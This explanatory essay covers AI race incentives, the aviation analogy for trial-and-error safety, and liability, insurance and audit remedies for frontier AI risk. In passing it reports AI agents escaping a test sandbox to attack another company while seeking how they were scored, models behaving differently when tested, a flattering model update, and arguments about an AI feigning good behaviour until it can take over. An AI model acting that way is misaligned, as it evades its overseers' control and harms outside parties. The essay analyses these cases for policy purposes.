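In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The next month Anthropic weakened the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under a version of the policy that took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this kind of change, though companies drop inconvenient promises for other reasons too. The condition about a lead best supports the race explanation, because the size of a company's lead doesn't affect whether its safeguards are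 adequate.

On September 12, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei, who had said his company could start a race to the top, also warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating developers in democratic countries, and eventually bringing in other countries, including authoritarian ones.

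A company can take only the first of these steps alone. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed on the need for a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan. Rivals who agree to limit development could break competition law, so Amodei asked for antitrust waivers. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He is right about inviting evaluators in, but his claim is less clearly true of an agreement on speed.

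"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the leading company, which has an obvious interest in rules that stop everyone where they are.

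But both firms in the two-firm example would welcome a rule that bound them both, even if they cared only about money, because it would raise their payoffs from 40 to 49. The executives' statements are therefore weak evidence of goodwill, but fairly good evidence that they feel pressure to race. Their conduct fits this, since the pauses of 2026 were short and Anthropic's weakened pledge depends on its rivals. The pressure is also financial. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that developers must outpace their competitors to earn it back.

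Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A legal speed limit would apply to all American developers, but not to Chinese ones.

### Rival governments

Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is difficult when countries are racing each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organization RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The rivalry gets worse when powerful new weapons, repeated encounters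 and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike are added to the model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that two governments competing to build AI can both move too early, even if each thinks a badly designed AI would ruin both countries. If each thinks ruin is equally likely whichever of them builds it, the danger gives neither a reason to let the other go first, and only the advantage of winning affects their decisions. The argument assumes that neither can reduce the danger by holding back. In the two-firm example, one firm's care cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. A government that could reduce the risk that much would have a reason to hold back, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

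Others doubt that the countries need to race at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the prize may be smaller than it seems and because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. They note that Trump rescinded an order requiring AI companies to make basic safety reports, and that his administration later issued a plan called "Winning the Race".

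Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses treat AI mainly as a contest for power. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to states. If they do, governments that think the danger is small will race even when each can see exactly what the other is doing.

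## Can AI be made safe by trial and error, as aircraft were?

A race between companies or countries would be less worrying if they could correct their mistakes. Early aircraft makers raced too, and flying is now one of the safest ways to travel. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe by trial and error, as aircraft did. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models.

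### Jet engines, bridges and slow adoption

Yann LeCun said that asking people to discuss AI safety now is like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. He thinks nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that nobody will switch on an untested superintelligence either.

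In a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, LeCun said that a company tries a product on a small scale and, if it does real harm, stops and corrects it (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He gave the example of cars, which at first had poor brakes and no seat belts. Engineers improved the brakes and added belts over time, and eventually a regulatory agency made sure that cars were safe. LeCun sees "no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and previous technological advances." In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he accepts that mistakes "may hurt some people," as happened with cars and airplanes.

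LeCun also has an answer if the engineering fails. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told reporters in Paris (Fortune, 2023).

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He says engineers build safety into a technology by developing it gradually, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges. Russell, however, was describing what AI research ought to become, and he later signed the 2023 letter asking developers to pause. Bridges can collapse, too, when they meet a force their engineers don't understand. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened.

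Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on AI spreading slowly than on engineers' habits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread, as electricity did, because people and organizations have to change how they work before they can use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, cites one of their examples: in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Like the Wildavskys, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

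### How aviation learned

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified every part they suspected. It put them back into service in March without knowing the cause. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, and 21 people died.

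This time the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Investigators put a complete fuselage into a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal tore at the corner of an opening. The navy had recovered much of the Elba wreck from the seabed, and the wreckage showed the same kind of damage. A public inquiry heard the evidence, so Boeing and other rivals also learned from it. Airlines did not fly passengers on a redesigned Comet until 1958.

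Later rules made this kind of investigation routine. Under an international agreement, accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish what they find, and regulators can order every airline to replace a part or stop flying.

The aviation industry also had to learn to use near misses. In 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain because the crew misunderstood the instructions for descent, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting such incidents since 1976.

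Engineers could learn from the Comet because its failures were obvious, killed dozens of people rather than millions, and left wreckage in which they could find the cause. The second grounding gave them time to redesign the aircraft before anyone flew in it again. Even so, aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers, as TIME pointed out in a note added to its interview with LeCun.

### Will anyone see the failure?

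Unlike an aircraft part, a language model may behave better when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might follow the rules during a test and break them afterward. Volkswagen's cars did the same in exhaust tests because engineers had programmed them to, but an AI model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for an engine.

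AI developers have some advantages over early aircraft makers. They can run a model millions of times without risking a pilot, and they can record everything it does, though the record helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's models had been getting into other organizations' systems for months before the company disclosed it.

LeCun's confidence also depended on good testing. In 2023, Kahn quoted him as saying that people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (closed computer environments). Three years later, OpenAI's agents left a sandbox during a test and attacked Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the incidents were "totally preventable." He may well be right, but his earlier argument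 assumed that developers would test competently, and he now says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

### Finding the cause

LeCun also told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." On this account, the break-ins happened because a barrier was badly built, which is an ordinary fault with an ordinary repair. But METR found that the agents seemed to be looking for how the test scored them, and no one had asked them to break into another company to find that out. This suggests a second cause in the agents' behavior, which a better barrier would contain but not remove.

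Faults are harder to remove from an AI model than from an aircraft. When a wing cracks, engineers can usually find the part that failed and make it stronger. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and developers often have to change it by further training, without being sure what else they are changing. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update was meant to improve its model but also made it flatter users.

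LeCun wants to build AI systems that choose each action by checking it against fixed objectives, including guardrails such as obeying people and not hurting them. When such a system misbehaved, engineers could look for the faulty guardrail and correct it. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this would be a gradual process, with some surprises on the way (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But he expected this design to need at least another decade of work, and he said of the models people were already using that "LLMs are not controllable."

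Companies have sold these models to hundreds of millions of people anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody deploys a system they can't make safe, unless language models are too weak to be very dangerous. LeCun believes they are. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that such models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24 that he said in Seoul the next month that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers and that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His case that today's models are safe rests mostly on their weakness, which could disappear as they improve. He also has a commercial interest in claiming that they can't lead to humanlike intelligence,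 because his company is building an alternative.

### Time before the next model

The Comet's designers had four years to apply what they had learned, but in September 2026 Anthropic released two new models within about three weeks of each other. Developers may also learn little about a new model by studying the faults of its predecessor, because the new one can have abilities that the old one lacked.

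On the other hand, faults in AI can be investigated and repaired much faster than faults in aircraft. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack less than two months after it happened. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within days, while the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. The success of trial and error depends on whether developers learn faster than their models become dangerous.

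A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let w be the chance that the next serious failure is a catastrophe rather than something people can recover from. After each failure, engineers fix what they can, so that a share ρ of the danger remains. Meanwhile new models multiply the danger by g before the next failure. The chance that the nth failure is a catastrophe, if none of the earlier ones was, is then

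w · (ρ · g)^(n − 1)

Suppose w is 1% and engineers remove a fifth of the danger after each failure, so ρ is 0.8. If new models are no more dangerous than old ones, g is 1, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 5%. If the danger grows by 20% between failures, the chance is about 22%. If it grows by 25%, the repairs only cancel the growth, so every failure carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe will eventually happen if failures keep coming. These numbers are invented to illustrate why reliably fixing faults is not enough to keep the risk low if the danger grows too quickly between failures.

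Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would keep g down if the danger grew with the number of customers. Hospitals and banks will probably take years to hand important decisions to AI, and someone may notice what goes wrong in that time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this slowness reveals more about the institutions than about the technology. The objection is strongest for AI developers, which don't have to wait for hospitals. According to the same reply, Claude wrote about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer was also running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a slower rollout to customers would not have prevented the attack.

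### What nobody can take back

In their conversation, Ng raised one exception to LeCun's comparison. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on containment rules for certain experiments with DNA. Ng thought they were right, because even the most powerful government cannot switch off an escaped germ. He considered AI different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. Fortune quotes LeCun making the same point, that an AI will run in a data center "with an off switch".

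This is true of a model that stays on its developer's computers, but not of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone can copy the file of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In 2023 Meta, LeCun's employer, tried to limit its LLaMA model to selected researchers, but the weights soon leaked onto the internet, as Kahn reported. If someone later finds a dangerous fault in such a model, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the fault can keep the old one. Large models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, though the cost of a given level of ability has tended to fall.

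LeCun supports open models and thinks they make society more resilient. He told Fridman that many groups will build AI, and that if one system goes rogue, the well-behaved ones can deal with it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." This might work well against spam or computer intrusions, where defenders can detect an attack and repair the damage. The argument is less convincing for an engineered disease, because the infection would keep spreading even if defenders found and stopped the AI that helped make it.

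In the same interview, LeCun doubted that language models help much with biological weapons, because making one takes laboratory skill. He compared it to building a rocket engine from instructions, where even experienced engineers have to "blow up a dozen of them before you get one that works." He was speaking in 2024, about models much weaker than today's. Engineers usually do learn from such failures, but they could not learn this way if the first explosion would do too much harm to risk.

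### The first serious failure could be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers cannot rely on trial and error to make superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, safe. Engineers can experiment on AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity. But their methods need to work on the first system that is strong enough, and that system will differ from all the ones they tested, if only because it could overpower humanity. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot bring back for repair. NASA had decades of experience when it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used pounds of force where another's expected metric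 units, though the agency could still build more probes.

The argument depends on several disputed claims. An AI would need goals that conflict with human survival, and enough power to act on them before anyone stopped it. It would also have to become that powerful without first failing in a way that let engineers learn how to prevent the disaster.

LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence will not be "an event" in which someone discovers a secret and turns on a machine. He said developers will build something as smart as a cat, then something smarter, and add guardrails as they go. He argued that a desire to dominate belongs to social species such as chimpanzees and baboons, and that AI will have it only if somebody builds it in. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting things slightly wrong would kill everyone. If progress is this gradual, a system strong enough to destroy humanity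 will have predecessors that were almost strong enough, and their failures should be serious enough to alarm people.

Gradual progress makes warnings more likely, but it doesn't ensure that the repairs still work on a stronger system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail there, because an AI would have reason to behave well only while it could not succeed in a takeover. They think repairs made on weak models would leave almost all the danger from the first overwhelmingly powerful one, so ρ in the calculation above would be close to 1 for the failure that matters most. Nobody can check this directly without building such a system.

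Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is more like the risk of nuclear war, which observation can't confirm or rule out in advance. Astronomers could predict the asteroid's path before it arrived, but AI researchers have no equally reliable way to predict how a future model will behave.

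Warnings help only if people act on them. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Volkswagen and Boeing remained giants of their industries after cutting corners. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, much as the Comet had returned to service in 1954 before anyone had explained its fault. They also think it disingenuous of Amodei to compare AI to cars and airplanes in testimony to Congress, when he has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10% to 25%, a risk no airline passenger would accept.

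### What the near misses of 2026 suggest

The break-ins fit LeCun's account in several ways. They did limited damage, developers disclosed them, and outside investigators studied the worst one. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so at least one company declined to release a system it could not make safe enough.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak AI systems to fail without killing everyone, so small early failures are poor evidence against their view. People's responses to those failures are better evidence. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents, while Amodei called for a slower pace. A warning that experts interpret in opposite ways may not produce the broad agreement to stop that LeCun's second line of defense requires.

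The incidents also count against Ng's 2023 prediction that there was no realistic risk of AI "escape" for decades or longer. He meant an AI that outwits all of humanity, and nothing like that has happened, but the agents did get out of the environment meant to contain them. In September, after OpenAI had paused some of its work and tightened its controls, another model gained limited access to the internet. The second incident did far less harm, which is consistent with the company learning from the first, but its controls still failed to contain the model.

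LeCun told Ng that governments should regulate products but that he saw no point in regulating research and development. Regulating only products would probably have missed both incidents, because they happened during development. Aviation rules do cover development. In the United States, companies must get permission before they fly an experimental aircraft, and they must test it over open water or thinly populated land.

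## Can liability, insurance and audits repair the incentive?

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can cover development work that rules about products don't. A court can make a developer pay for a break-in by its AI agents whether they escaped its control during a test or after a sale. Liability also gives people who have no dealings with the company some power over it, because they can sue if it harms them.

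In the earlier example, a developer would have to spend $20 million to isolate its tests. The precaution was worth $55 million to society, but only $5 million to a developer that ignored outsiders' losses. If courts make the developer compensate outsiders in full, the precaution is worth $55 million to it too. The developer then isolates its tests, and no official has to work out how to do it.

### Paying for harm, or only for carelessness

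The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares two rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best x for society makes the following sum as small as possible:

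x + p(x) · h

A strictly liable firm bears exactly this cost, so it chooses the best level of care, x. A firm under the negligence rule also chooses it if the court requires that much care, because a firm that meets the standard pays no damages.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose a developer expects to gain $6 million from a test that, even when properly isolated, has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, so under strict liability the developer cancels the test. It goes ahead under negligence, because a careful company doesn't pay for accidents. Shavell notes that courts may lack the information to judge how much of an activity, including research, a firm should do. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that an American plaintiff has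 to name a reasonable precaution that the AI developer neglected, and that under current law, not building the system doesn't count as one.

Both rules are weaker when victims can't sue. If only one in four victims can trace a break-in to the developer, damages have to be four times the harm to give the developer the right incentive. Shavell's formula sets damages at h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance that the firm has to pay. He also reports that the legal process costs a dollar or more, on average, for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance could compensate victims much more cheaply, so he thinks lawsuits are worth their cost mainly if they make people careful.

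### Courts or regulators?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. Lawsuits work better if the firm knows more about its risks than a regulator does. Rules work better if the firm couldn't pay for the harm, or if it probably wouldn't be sued. The fourth consideration is running costs, which tend to favor lawsuits because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to visit firms that never have one.

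A tribunal was a good way to handle the Air Canada chatbot's mistake because the customer knew who had misled him, the airline could easily afford C$800, and inspecting every chatbot in advance would cost far more than such mistakes do. By contrast, no developer could pay for catastrophic harm from a frontier model, and the courts might not be working afterward. Because there are so few frontier developers, supervising them would also cost little compared with what is at stake. The only consideration favoring lawsuits here is that developers know much more about their models than any agency does.

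Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability gives developers a reason not to look for new dangers or disclose them, because their findings could help somebody sue. He concludes that AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate the risks properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability because it makes developers bear the risks they create for other people. Weil rejects the view, which Ramakrishnan and two colleagues had defended, that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

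Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, a regulator that knows little about AI could still require developers to isolate their tests, and the threat of lawsuits could lead developers to take further precautions that only they know about.

### Harm larger than the company

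A company is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build it just because it can't lose more than it owns.

Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, and spending $50 billion would remove the risk. Society's expected loss is $200 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the firm can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Its calculation would be the same if the disaster did $40 trillion of harm.

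The precaution would be profitable only for a firm worth more than $5 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Much of that value would disappear after a disaster, so the victims could not collect it.

Negligence preserves the incentive to take precautions somewhat better than strict liability does. Suppose the firm could halve the risk for $6 billion, and a disaster would hurt it only through lawsuits. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers its expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, which isn't worth $6 billion. Under negligence, if courts accept the precaution as sufficient care, the firm escapes liability and saves $10 billion, so it takes the precaution. It still wouldn't take the $50 billion precaution under either rule.

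Shavell considers several remedies. A minimum asset requirement would keep out small firms, including some that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. Courts could also hold a company's owners responsible. If the firm's backers had another $4 trillion that victims could claim, the $50 billion precaution would just break even. But holding the backers liable would make the product safer only if they had some control over how the firm ran its tests. The threat of prison may deter managers who don't fear bankruptcy, though criminal punishment is also costly for society.

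There is evidence that companies respond to these limits. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against the environmental damage they might leave behind. Small producers then did less damage and produced less, while large ones, which could already afford to clean up, hardly changed.

A struggling company may take even less care than we would expect from its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms want to survive so they can earn future profits. A firm may take more care than is efficient if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it saves money on safety if the main threat is weak profits. Weak profits could easily be the main threat to an AI developer that must repay enormous investments before its rivals overtake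 it.

### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because nobody could sue after human extinction. If an AI system caused limited harm that could have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation, to cover the risk the developer had imposed on everyone else.

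Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* discusses a system that causes a small harm and reveals its misalignment early, so people can reprogram it or shut it down. A system that better understood its situation might have pretended to serve its users until it could escape human control. Compensation for the small harm does not account for the risk that the developer could have produced the second kind of system.

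Suppose the trillion-dollar firm also has a 10% chance of a near miss. A court would have to charge it $2 trillion after the near miss to cover the $200 billion of expected harm from the catastrophe. The firm could pay only half of that, but it would have a 10% chance of losing everything in court as well as a 1% chance of losing everything in the catastrophe. Its expected loss would be about $110 billion, so it would spend the $50 billion on the precaution, as long as the precaution also prevents near misses.

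If the chance of a near miss is only 2%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the firm does nothing. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that his plan wouldn't work very well if developers expected few near misses. He also saw that a company might prevent near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, so he would base the damages on how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

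Courts would have trouble estimating that risk. A near miss would cost the firm $2 trillion if jurors put the chance of the catastrophe at 1%, but $20 billion if they put it at 0.01%. AI experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100, and each side in a lawsuit would hire experts whose estimates helped its case.

American law is another obstacle. As Weil explains, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. But the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages for a near miss that did $1 billion of harm would therefore rarely reach $10 billion, and because the limit is constitutional, a new law might not get around it.

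The proposal could also make it harder to learn from near misses. Pilots report theirs to NASA partly because the system is confidential. A developer that might owe $2 trillion for an incident would have a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 that outsiders might not otherwise have traced to them. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, but a large discount would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

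### What victims can claim now

Ordinary negligence law leaves some victims of AI with no claim. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI model that repeatedly gets into a company's database. It damages nothing, but the company must spend a lot of money finding out what happened and protecting itself. A person who did this might be breaking a federal law against computer misuse, but tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, offers the company no remedy. Some victims of the 2026 break-ins may be in this position. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, he would let a jury find the developer negligent without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

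The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

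This repairs the incentive to prevent the kinds of harm that chatbots allegedly did to some users. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a company's business losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It also doesn't cover a model that stays inside its developer's laboratory, because nobody has put it on the market. The European Commission proposed a second law to make it easier for victims to prove negligence by AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

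### When an insurer makes its customer careful

Requiring firms to insure could in principle solve the problem of the judgment-proof firm. A fair premium for the trillion-dollar firm would be $200 billion, the expected harm. If the insurer waived the premium once the firm had removed the risk, the firm would spend $50 billion on removing it to save $200 billion. It wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because $190 billion of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims.

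Whether compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can see what the firm does. Shavell describes an electric company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium. The insurance also means the company no longer risks losing its own $200 million in an accident, so it has less reason to train them than if it were uninsured. Compulsory insurance can therefore make an industry less safe.

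*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this loss of care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless firms more, make firms bear part of each loss, inspect them or refuse to cover them. They can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers do. Insurers are likely to have the most influence where companies would otherwise take too little care, so insurance is more promising for rare disasters that injure strangers than for faults that annoy customers.

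Insurers often fail to make their clients safer. They may underprice a risk to win customers, or ask for paperwork that does little for safety. Some help their clients hide information. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often bring in lawyers after a data breach, and that these lawyers discourage investigators from writing down their findings because the victims' lawyers might obtain them. The client pays less in court, but nobody else learns how the breach happened.

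*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have no competitors, so it would not have to underprice the risk. Developers would pay for each other's disasters, so each would want the others to be careful. The requirement would not cover routine risks, and a developer couldn't satisfy it by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from such a requirement, although he says the company didn't pay for the research.

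In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers an exclusion for generative AI from January 2026. One fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers can't spread a risk that strikes all their customers together.

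Insurers have begun to cover smaller AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London that covers companies when their AI tools perform worse than expected. An insurer can test such a tool and collect years of claims, as it does with cars, but it can't do this for a catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that insurance might not cover one.

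Insurers can be judgment-proof as well. Suppose a mutual has $100 billion to pay claims. That is the most it can lose in the $20 trillion disaster, so a 1% chance of the disaster gives it an expected loss of $1 billion, and it needs to charge roughly that much. The firm won't spend $50 billion to avoid a $1 billion premium. The mutual could still refuse to insure a firm that didn't take the precaution, and if the law required insurance, the refusal would stop the firm from operating. The insurer would then protect the public mainly by deciding which firms may operate, as a licensing agency does.

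### Nuclear power's experience

American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance and a cap on liability since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so the government promised another $500 million and freed the industry from claims above the total. Operators now carry $500 million of insurance for each site and must all contribute after a serious accident anywhere in the industry, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Japan has estimated the cost of its 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

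The liability cap let companies build reactors they would have considered too risky to own, so it subsidizes danger as well as electricity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the government charged an essentially flat rate for its promise, which gave operators no reason to be safer. But sharing the cost of accidents gave each operator a reason to care about the others' safety.

A similar worry led the nuclear industry to create its own inspection body. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the operators realized that the public would blame all of them for the next accident. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experts, many of them from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the companies' chief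 executives how they compare with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with much of the improvement in American plants after 1979. But he describes how Philadelphia Electric ignored its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies worked once the government had shown it could close a plant.

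AI developers share a reputation too, and a disaster at one of them would probably bring strict rules for all. But they would find it harder than electric companies did to share what they know. Most electric companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could tell a plant in another state how to train its operators without losing customers. An inspector from Google who spent weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that Google could use to win business. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own staff, or strict limits on what inspectors could take back to their employers.

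### Who hires the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement on a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their own were accurate.

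Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited, especially the dirtiest, also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

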